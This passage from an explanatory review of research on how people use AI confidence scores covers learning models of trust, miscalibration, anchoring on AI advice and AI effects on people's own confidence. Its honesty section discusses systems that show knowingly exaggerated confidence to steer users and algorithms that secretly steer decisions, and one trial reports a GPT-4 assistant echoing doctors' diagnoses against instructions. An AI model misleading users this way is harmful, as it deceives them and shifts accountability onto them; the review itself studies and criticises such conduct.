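| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI did worse at first than people using the standard one, but did equally well by the end. If experience with an AI always closed this gap, calibration would matter only at the beginning.

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model of how people translate the AI's confidence c into a belief v, the probability that it is right:

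log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c

The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly a person responds to differences in confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's numbers literally. On average, participants started at about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they believed an answer given with 50% confidence was right 65% of the time.

After each round, the model compares the belief with what happened. The prediction error is 1 − v if the AI was right and 0 − v if it was wrong. Both numbers then change in proportion to it:

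new b = b + learning rate for b × prediction error

new w = w + learning rate for w × prediction error × log-odds of c

For example, suppose the overconfident AI reports 80% and is wrong. An average participant at the start puts its chance of being right at 83%, so the prediction error is −0.83. In this condition, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust b and 0.05 for w, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w barely changes. The next time the AI reports 80%, the participant puts its chance of being right at 75%.

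Over 50 rounds, baseline trust among people with the overconfident AI fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while w rose to almost 3. By then they believed that an answer at 60% confidence was right only about a third of the time, down from 70% at the start, but they still trusted answers at 80%. They had learned roughly how confident the AI had to be for its answers to be reliable, rather than just to distrust it in general.

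To use the reversed AI well, people needed a negative w, which meant reading the AI's confidence backward. Of the people with this AI, 44% failed to learn this and were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% of the people with the other AIs did that badly. Those who failed with the reversed AI ended with a w of about zero, so they had just stopped using its confidence. Their estimated learning rate for w after the AI's errors was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for those who succeeded.

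This is good evidence that people can adjust to a consistent exaggeration, but weak evidence of how a calibrated AI would compare, because even the "standard" AI was not strictly calibrated. It was right half the time overall, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers so sharply that answers given with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. People who used it also had to learn what its numbers meant, which is why they improved almost as much as the others.

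Learning in this model depends on immediate feedback, because a person who doesn't know whether the AI was right has no prediction error to learn from. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that late or missing feedback would make the task harder. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants without feedback mostly failed to notice that their AI was overconfident.

Some professionals do get such feedback. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who start an antibiotic before the laboratory has finished testing whether the infection resists it, and who learn the result soon afterward. In the researchers' theory, people who learn the right threshold for acting on an AI's advice don't need calibrated numbers, because any display that keeps the numbers in the same order works equally well once they know its threshold. But they have to learn a new threshold whenever the display changes,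 so a software update that made an AI better calibrated could make its experienced users' decisions worse for a while.

### What happens when people notice?

People who learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence will also adjust to confidence that a developer has exaggerated for their benefit. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and acknowledge treating people's reactions as fixed. Over a longer period, users might discount the exaggerated confidence until the benefit disappeared.

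They might also overreact. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI had answered a question correctly. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Each person saw 60 answers with the AI's confidence in each, and learned after each bet whether the AI was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite confidence between 70% and 100%. For another group, answers 11 to 15 were all right despite confidence between 10% and 40%.

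The five confident errors had a lasting effect. People who saw them bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no such errors, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. People who had seen correct answers given with low confidence earned 4.2 cents, although their bets fell less.

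In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident errors from none to nine. From the 19th question on, people earned an average of 207 cents if they had seen none, 188 cents after one, 158 after five and 118 after nine. Those who saw five or more judged the AI better again toward the end, but they did not bet more boldly.

During the rest of the game, the AI's right answers came with 45–85% confidence and its wrong ones with 20–55%. The five confident errors in a row were unusually jarring because every answer above 55% had been right until then. An AI with mildly exaggerated confidence would make occasional confident errors from the start, and people might get used to them. Dhuliawala and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study effects over time. Still, exaggeration makes confident errors more frequent, and these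 errors damaged trust more than right answers given with low confidence did.

A correction can also stop working once the user knows about it. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) imagine a loan manager who treats a stated 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this shows 94% instead, and the manager acts as if the chance were 80%. If someone tells the manager what the algorithm does, the manager works out from the 94% that the actual figure is 80%, and treats it as 67% again.

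The result is worse when the algorithm's goal differs from the person's. Xu and Dean analyze a decision maker who deliberately favors some applicants. Suppose a loan officer wants to treat these applicants as if their odds of repayment were twice as high. For an applicant with a 50% chance, the algorithm shows 33%, so that doubling the odds leads back to 50%. The officer notices and doubles the odds twice. The algorithm is then adjusted to show 20%, then 11%, and so on, until almost everyone gets a very low number and the numbers carry little information.

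If both sides instead choose their strategies at the same time, Xu and Dean show that the algorithm can only communicate ranges, such as "between 40% and 60%". The further apart the two sides' aims are, the fewer ranges the algorithm can use. In the extreme case, it gives the same recommendation for everyone and the officer ignores it. The proof assumes that the algorithm has all the information the officer has, which is rarely true.

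### The honesty objection

Showing people a number that the developer knows to be wrong misleads them, even if they decide better as a result. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user" and that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They aimed to show that developers should consider how people respond to an AI. Showing a knowingly wrong number would also conflict with the calibration expected of Claude in Anthropic's constitution.

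Xu and Dean also worry that when an algorithm presented as an aid secretly steers decisions, the human judge or loan officer remains accountable for choices that the designer has largely made. They call this "accountability laundering". Li and colleagues warn that a company could use the same technique to push people into choices that harm them. They ask, without answering, whether the industry should prohibit all such manipulation or permit it when developers mean well.

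A practical problem is that people use the same number for different purposes. Suppose a display turns 80% into 94% because that helps most users choose between two answers. A surgeon who operates only above 90% will operate on patients whose actual chance of success is 80%. Anyone who puts the number into a calculation or passes it on to a colleague will spread the error. Developers may also distort numbers for different purposes, and a display designed for one may not suit another. Exaggerated confidence improved decisions about paintings, while the miscalibrated AI in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* improved people's own calibration.

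The right distortion also depends on the person. A display that corrects for γ = 0.71 will make people overconfident if they take probabilities literally. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that with perfect knowledge of an individual's biases, the best adjustment could be upward or downward, depending on the person and the case. Their American display also worked for people in the UK, but these were similar online participants doing two of the same tasks. The researchers did not test experts, and the AI was generally more accurate than the individuals it advised.

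The stakes were low in all of these experiments, usually a few cents per question. Li and colleagues suggest that people may be more conservative when a mistake has serious consequences, as in medicine or the military. If so, a display fitted to online participants could show too much or too little confidence for a hospital. More cautious doctors might need to see higher confidence before accepting good advice, but a confident error would also do more harm.

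Developers can pursue some of the same benefits without false numbers. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's card game, each number from the realigned AI was still an honest estimate for people with a given level of confidence, although the gain was small. On the painting task, it might have been enough to tell people that the AI was right nine times in ten, a truthful reason to rely on it more.

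## Does calibrated advice reduce anchoring?

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchor carried no information about the correct answer. Someone who works with an AI has two possible anchors, the AI's answer and their own, and both are usually informative. The person may stay too close to whichever comes first. Calibrated confidence could help in either case, because it indicates how far the AI's answer should move them.

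When the answer is a number, researchers often measure that movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its estimate. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination uses this weight:

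best weight = person's average squared error / (person's average squared error + AI's average squared error)

If a person's estimates are typically off by 15 points and the AI's by 10, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 225 / (225 + 100) = 0.69. Someone who gives it more weight is anchoring on the AI, and someone who gives it less is anchoring on their own first estimate. If the AI wrongly reported a typical error of only 5 points, the best weight would appear to be 0.90, and even a rational user would give the AI's estimate too much weight. Calibration would fix that error, but not a user's tendency to give accurate information the wrong weight.

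### More time to disagree

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on anchoring to an AI's answer. It is based on the theory that people adjust away from an anchor step by step and stop once they reach a plausible answer. Adjusting takes effort, so people with more time should find it easier to abandon a wrong answer.

In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as absences, past failures and the parents' education. They practiced on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that fit the claim. On new students, the AI was right only about 67% of the time. The researchers then flipped eight of its correct predictions among the 36 test questions, so the predictions people saw were right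 58% of the time.

Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question and could not move on early. They disagreed with 48% of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other questions, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had.

The evidence is thin. Each person saw only two flipped predictions at each time limit, which gives 94 decisions per limit across the group. Disagreement rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Collins notes that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and suspects an error in the 10% figure because it is so low.

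The result has another explanation. Someone who has studied a student's record for only ten seconds knows less about that student, so they have good reason to rely more on the AI. More time would then increase disagreement with the AI even among people with no anchoring bias.

### What the confidence label added

In the second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide how much time people got. They recruited 479 people for the same task but trained the AI without three important facts that participants could see, such as weekly study hours. They again described the AI as 85% accurate, although it was right on only 60% of the 40 test questions. Its confidence was below 75% on half of those questions.

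One group worked without the AI. The other four saw its answers and had the same average time per question:

| Group | Seconds per question | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
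| Same, with its confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 10 or 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving people more time when the AI was unsure achieved almost nothing by itself. It may have backfired on questions where the AI was confident, since people agreed with its answers 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups given constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest participants grew suspicious of the AI because they kept getting extra time on its weakest answers.

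Adding the confidence label, with the same timing, raised people's accuracy by about six percentage points on questions where the AI was unsure and wrong. No group saw the label without the timing changes, so it is unclear whether the label would have worked alone. Even with both, people scored 18 points lower on these questions than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI.

The label made little difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong and unsure on about ten of the 40 questions, so a six-point gain on those questions would raise overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The actual difference between the two groups was 0.9 points, and the label group was not significantly more accurate overall than the other groups with AI.

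This study did not test calibrated advice either. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's confidence was spread evenly, which implies an average of about 75%, well above its accuracy of 60%. The confidence labels still gave people useful information, since answers labeled "high" were right 70% of the time and those labeled "low" about 50%.

### Is following reliable advice a bias?

Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring with a version of Bayes' rule. In simplified form:

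odds of an answer = odds from the person's own evidence × (odds from the AI's advice)^β

If β is 1, the person gives the advice its proper weight, and if β is greater than 1, they are anchoring on it. But the proper weight is hard to decide. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the predictions were right 85% of the time, which would justify odds of 5.7 to 1. The predictions were actually right 58% of the time, which justifies odds of only 1.4 to 1. Since 1.4 to the power of 5.2 is 5.7, someone who believed the researchers and reasoned perfectly would appear to be anchoring severely, with a β of 5.2.

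Collins makes this objection without the arithmetic. The researchers told people that the AI was reliable, and the practice questions confirmed it. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information that was designed to deceive them. A few apparent mistakes should not overturn a well-supported belief, just as two heads in a row should not convince anyone that an ordinary coin is unfair. To do as well as people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong, participants would have had to ignore it on those questions only, and they had no way of knowing which they were.

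The AI's answers also helped when they were right. The paper's averages imply that people working alone correctly answered about 70% of the questions the AI got right. With the AI and constant time, people answered between 80% and 87% of them correctly. Collins observes that across the groups, whatever made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the AI was about as accurate as its users, so following it more or less often made little difference.

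Collins argues that with better models, the usual problem is that people adjust the output too much. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), some participants chose to use a statistical model's forecasts, which they could alter. Collins reanalyzed the data and found that small adjustments left accuracy about the same. When participants could change ten forecasts as much as they liked, they made them less accurate. Collins suspects that if the AI in the student experiment had really been 85% accurate, researchers would now be discussing "insufficient anchoring".

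Collins's argument undermines the experiments as evidence of bias, but it does not show that people weigh AI advice correctly, since people can have good reason to trust an AI and still trust it too much.

### What would settle the question

One solution is an AI answer that carries no information, like the number from the wheel. Martínez and Martínez propose something similar for studies of doctors. Some doctors would get a meaningless cue, such as hearing that this is the 47th patient of the day, and others would get a cue that suggests a diagnosis. Half of each group would write down their own ideas before the cue and half afterward.

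An even simpler test would use an AI that guesses at random on questions with two equally likely answers and reports 50% confidence. This AI is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are worthless. If people who understood this still chose its answers more than half the time, they would be anchoring despite its accurate confidence reports. If they did so only when the 50% was hidden, showing them calibrated confidence would have removed the bias.

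Another solution is to measure the weight people give an AI's estimates and compare it with the correct weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured the first but not the second. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 when experts had ten seconds per image.

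Rosbach and colleagues call a weight of 0.44 a moderate anchoring effect, but they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for independent, well-meant advice, and that people usually give advice only about 0.3. By these standards, 0.44 is at least as likely to be too low as too high. The experts' average error also fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

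The figure may also overstate the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without the AI, and a second look at an image can bring an expert closer to the truth. Because the AI's estimates also tracked the truth, they could have received some weight in the model even if the experts had ignored them. Still, the experts moved toward the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better. They could not know when it was worse, and the display did not show the AI's confidence.

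A much larger experiment, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), measured how people's beliefs move when an AI gives a recommendation without a probability. In it, 377 Americans saw photos of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 such revisions, estimates moved an average of seven percentage points toward the recommendation.

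Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI disagreed, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a strong belief. This is not the pattern Bayes' rule would produce if people gave every recommendation the same weight. For example, a recommendation that triples the odds of "over 21" should move someone from 50% to 75%, but from 5% only to 14%. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy and error rates showed the same pattern as those who did not.

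This can be consistent with the earlier finding that confident people are less likely to adopt an AI's conflicting answer, because a person who moves from 5% to 30% has changed their belief a lot but still gives the same answer. An experiment that records only final answers would miss that change and might count the person as anchored on their first answer.

Even this large data set is not enough to establish the correct weight to give advice. Kovach and colleagues point out that advice of unknown reliability has no single correct response. A rational person who starts out unsure could make almost any revision if the AI's errors may also be related to their own. Researchers need to know how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases before they can call a weight too high or too low.

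According to Kovach and colleagues, a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) comes closer. It estimated how radiologists combine their own view of an X-ray with an AI's prediction, and its results suggest that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. This supports Collins's view that people more often rely too much on their own judgment than on a good model's.

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI's calibration and measured anchoring directly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares a perfectly calibrated simulated AI with an overconfident one, but it studies whether people rely on the AI appropriately, and inappropriate reliance can have causes other than anchoring. The two AIs also differ in accuracy. Both report confidence between 50% and 95%, but the calibrated one is right about 72% of the time and the overconfident one about 65%. An experiment on anchoring would have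 to keep the AI's answers the same and change only its stated confidence.

### When the person answers first

People can avoid anchoring on an AI's advice by answering before they see it. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), a theoretical paper, shows why this can matter. In its model, an AI ranks several options and passes a short list to a person, who picks one. If the person treats the AI's ranking as the truth and adds only their own mistakes, the pair always does worse than the AI alone, however skilled the person is. The person can improve on the AI only by contributing something the AI did not provide.

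Experiments suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice protects people from some of its mistakes. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong advice when they made a provisional decision first. But people may then anchor on their own answer. According to a summary in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who answer first are less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate. People who see the AI's answer first work faster and feel more confident.

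*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 doctors could use a customized version of GPT-4 either from the start or only after giving their own answers. They worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. The second group answered with conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. Graders who did not know where the answers came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

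Doctors who used the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who used it second scored 75% before they saw the AI's answers and 82% afterward. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups of doctors was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

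That gap could mean that doctors who answered first held on to their initial ideas, though they did revise many of them. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI's advice improved their scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. But the trial can't isolate the effect of doctors anchoring on their own answers, because those answers also influenced the AI's.

The researchers had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but when they later checked 58 cases, they found that it often had not. When the AI had seen the doctor's answers, it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not seen any answers, it listed all three diagnoses from a doctor who had worked alone on the same case only 3% of the time. Doctors who answered first therefore got less independent advice, which could explain their lower scores even if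 they weighed the advice perfectly.

### Anchoring on an unaided diagnosis

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a medical language model from Google, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty doctors first listed possible diagnoses without help, then revised their lists using either AMIE or an internet search and other standard resources. AMIE's chat window already contained the case description but not the doctor's list, which made it harder for AMIE to copy the doctor's first answers.

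The correct diagnosis appeared in 34% of the doctors' unaided lists, 44% of those they revised with search, 52% of those they revised with AMIE, and 59% of AMIE's own lists. AMIE's lists were often longer than the doctors', but it did equally well when the researchers cut its lists to the same length, so length does not explain its lead.

In interviews, the researchers learned that doctors tended to anchor on their unaided lists, and the researchers suggest that the two-stage design may have made this worse. They did not measure anchoring, so the seven-point gap between AMIE and the doctors who used it is only indirect evidence. Doctors also removed suggestions they thought were wrong or irrelevant, and even sensible filtering will sometimes remove a correct diagnosis. After using AMIE, they added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11.

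The doctors also said that AMIE should indicate when it is unsure. This would probably have affected how much they trusted its suggestions. Calibrated confidence might have persuaded them to add a diagnosis they had missed or to ignore a weak suggestion. Neither medical experiment tested this, although Everett and colleagues also mention well-calibrated confidence as a way to combine a doctor's judgment with an AI's.

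### Using anchoring on purpose

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) varied from case to case whether people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. When the AI was more likely to be right, they showed its answer immediately so that people would anchor on it. When the person was more likely to be right, they asked for the person's answer first. This method requires estimating both the person's and the AI's accuracy on each case.

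To estimate how likely a participant was to be right, the researchers first had participants predict whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Software turned each participant's answers into simple if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new case, the software calculated how often those rules would have given the right answer on the ten most similar past cases, giving more weight to the more similar ones. In a pilot study with 30 people, these estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with people's actual accuracy, so they were informative but far from precise.

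In the main experiment, 289 people in five groups then judged another 20 cases. The AI was right 70% of the time:

| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer with its calibrated confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer with both sides' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| AI's answer first if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise after their own | 76.7% |
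| AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right, but always its explanation | 75.4% |

Showing calibrated confidence alone was no better than having no AI. It made people agree more with the AI whether the AI was right or wrong. Changing the order raised accuracy by almost five points compared with showing confidence alone, which was a statistically significant difference. The gains from the other two methods fell just short of significance.

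Changing the order also reduced agreement with wrong advice without significantly reducing agreement with right advice, an exception to the trade-off Collins found in the student experiment. The change encouraged people to trust themselves mainly where they had an advantage.

It is less clear that anchoring produced the gain. Ma and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, not how strongly its answer influenced them. Displaying the person's and the AI's chances of being right worked almost as well without changing the order. People may have needed to know how their own reliability compared with the AI's, which they could not learn from the AI's confidence.

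Hiding the AI's answer removes that anchor, but people then can't use the answer to correct their mistakes. The group that saw only explanations when the person was more likely than the AI to be right missed some correct advice, and did worse in those cases than the groups that eventually saw the answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found a similar trade-off among clinicians using an AI that analyzed chest X-rays and patient records. When the AI withheld some of its predictions, automation bias did less harm overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease.

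## Does it make people's own confidence more accurate?

An AI can help people give more right answers and still leave them more overconfident, if their confidence rises more than their accuracy. An AI that reports doubt might instead make people less sure of answers that don't deserve much confidence. People's confidence matters because they use it to decide when to follow advice and how much to risk on being right.

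### More right answers, but even more confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote yes-or-no questions that language models were unlikely to have seen in training, by combining facts from a public database using simple rules. For example, if a writer lives in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the writer lives in Japan.

People answered ten of these questions, said how likely each answer was to be right, and could then revise both the answer and the confidence. One group revised without help. A second group saw the answer of one of three language models (GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1) before revising, and a third also saw how confident the model was. Payment rewarded people for reporting their confidence honestly. The main analysis covers 1,161 people and excludes those who reported less than 50% confidence on at least half of their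 answers, which makes little sense when there are only two options.

| What people saw | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 | 14.6 |

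People who saw the model's answer were 5.6 percentage points more accurate than people who got no help, but also 4.2 points more overconfident. People who also saw the model's confidence were about 7 points more accurate and 7.6 points more overconfident than people who got no help. Compared with seeing the answer alone, the increase in overconfidence was significantly larger, but the gain in accuracy was not.

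This experiment tested miscalibrated advice, because the models' reported confidence far exceeded their accuracy. GPT-4o answered 68% of the questions correctly but reported 94% confidence on average. The figures were 81% and 96% for o1, and 62% and 85% for Llama 3.1.

The models' confidence was still informative. A straight line that Sun and colleagues fitted to a larger set of questions puts GPT-4o's accuracy at about 80% when it reported 100% confidence, but only about 54% when it reported 90%. Users had no way of knowing that such a small drop in confidence meant such a large drop in accuracy. When a model reported less than 90%, seeing its answer did not make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 if they also saw the model's confidence. When a model reported more than 90%, people's accuracy rose by 10 to 13 points and their overconfidence by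 at most 4.

Calibration might therefore have prevented much of the harm. A calibrated display would have shown 54% confidence where GPT-4o reported 90%, and few people would become surer of an answer after seeing that. Some of the harm might have remained, because people who saw the answer without a confidence number still became 11 points more confident and only 6 points more accurate.

Nearly all of these changes came from answers people had been unsure about. When people's starting confidence was below the median, seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the model's confidence, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1 points.

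This is the opposite of what would correct overconfidence. In a separate experiment without AI, people who were 100% sure were right only 81% of the time, while people who reported 50% confidence were right 54% of the time. So the models left overconfidence in place among people who were certain and added it among people who were unsure, who had shown almost none.

People are better off with the AI if only their answer matters, but they can be worse off if they also act on their confidence. For example, someone in the third group might be able to pay $80 for a bet that returns $100 if their answer is right. Before seeing the AI's answer, they are about 68% sure and turn the bet down. Afterward they are about 85% sure and accept it, but they are right only 70% of the time, so they lose $10 on average. Sun and colleagues use an economic model to make the same point about investments in general.

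AI support can make people either overconfident or underconfident. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of help or none. Those who worked unaided were the best calibrated. Help with judgment made people overconfident, while help with both memory and judgment made them underconfident.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

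People can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always say that they didn't know. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

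In the first experiment, people without the AI answered "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know":

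| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, 812 people | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment reminders, 843 people | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, payment reminders, 853 people | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
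| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people who had the AI made them more accurate, and they asked for its advice less often when they had the choice. But payment did little to restore their willingness to say "I don't know". Even when they were reminded of the payment before every question, they declined to answer at most 8% of the time, compared with about 40% for people without the AI.

The first of these three experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI or money, people's confidence averaged 30 and they were right 28% of the time, so their confidence was about right on average. With the AI, their confidence averaged 76 and they were right 10% of the time. Adding money narrowed the gap only slightly, with confidence averaging 74 and 17% of answers right.

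The AI's answers gave no hint of uncertainty. When asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the AI said in one recorded answer that Monica, "played by Monica Bellucci", drives an Alfa Romeo. A different actress plays Monica, and the car is a Toyota. A calibrated AI would have attached very low confidence to such answers or declined to answer. The experiments show how much damage errors stated without uncertainty can do, but they can't show whether calibrated confidence would have prevented it. A natural next step is to show people the same wrong answers with 10% confidence attached.

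Participants did not know that the AI's advice was usually wrong, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. It was reasonable to expect useful advice, because the researchers found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. Under the payment rule, people should give any answer they think is more likely right than wrong. Collins raised the same objection to the anchoring experiments with students. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

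### Confidence drifts toward the AI's

Both of these experiments measured confidence while people could see or ask for the AI's answer. To find out what effect remains once the AI is gone, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people judge whether others earned more than $50,000 a year (*As Confidence Aligns*). Everyone judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its 40 cases and reported 80.4% confidence on average, so its confidence was accurate overall. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

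For each case in the second stage, people stated their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's over the 40 cases, and it stayed closer in the last stage, when they no longer saw the AI's answers. People who had been less confident than the AI tended to become more confident, and some who had been more confident became less so.

It made no clear difference whether the AI gave people advice, made the decision while they only watched, or worked with them under a rule that adopted whichever answer came with more confidence. The drift was weaker among people who learned after every case whether they were right, and by the last stage the gap between their confidence and the AI's no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start.

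For most people, this drift was in the wrong direction. Someone who is right 64% of the time and feels 72% sure is overconfident by 8 points. If their confidence drifts up to 76%, they are overconfident by 12. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. The drift could help the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI and, up to a point, the 44 who were underconfident.

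The AI's 80% confidence was accurate for its own answers, but people became overconfident because they adopted a similar level of confidence in their own, less accurate answers. Better calibration of the AI would not have prevented this.

Among people who received the AI's answers as advice, those with larger calibration errors rejected right advice more often, accepted wrong advice less often, and ended up with fewer right answers. Being too sure of their own answers could explain this pattern, but the correlation doesn't prove that overconfidence caused it.

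No group did the middle 40 cases without an AI, which weakens the evidence that people's confidence drifted toward the AI's. The change could also have come from practice, or from the tendency of people with unusually high or low average confidence in one set of cases to be less extreme in the next. People's confidence did move closer to the AI's when the AI was introduced, but comparing people randomly assigned to different displays would be more convincing.

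### What novices learned from an underconfident AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the November 2026 preprint by Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues, makes that comparison. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first saw 40 examples, then judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the right answer. In the final test they saw neither, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score. The researchers preregistered the design and main analyses.

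Everyone saw predictions from the same neural network, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious because the network had learned from human annotators' judgments. A second group saw those probabilities after the researchers calibrated them. A third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

| What people saw | AI's squared calibration error | People's error before | People's error in the final test | Right before | Right in the final test |
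|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, underconfident probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70% | 74% |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 69% | 72% |
| Labels only | – | 0.067 | 0.067 | 67% | 70% |

Only the underconfident display improved people's calibration. Expected calibration error fell from about 21 percentage points to 16 among people who saw that display, and stayed at 21 or 22 in the other two groups.

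The improvement made their probabilities more useful. The preprint's averages imply that the underconfident group's Brier score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.255 to 0.223. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The score of people who saw the calibrated display worsened slightly, from about 0.253 to 0.257.

The calibrated display failed to help because the AI was much better at the task than the novices. To be calibrated, an AI that is right 94% of the time has to be almost certain in most cases, and this one gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the cells. The novices gave such extreme answers almost half the time, although they were right on only about 70% of the cells. They needed an example of more moderate confidence, which the underconfident display provided.

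On this explanation, the AI's effect depended on how its confidence compared with the level that suited the learner, not on miscalibration in itself. A calibrated AI that was right only about 70% of the time should then teach overconfident novices just as well, and underconfident learners would need a more confident AI than they would otherwise get. The preprint used only one AI at one level of accuracy, so it can't confirm either prediction.

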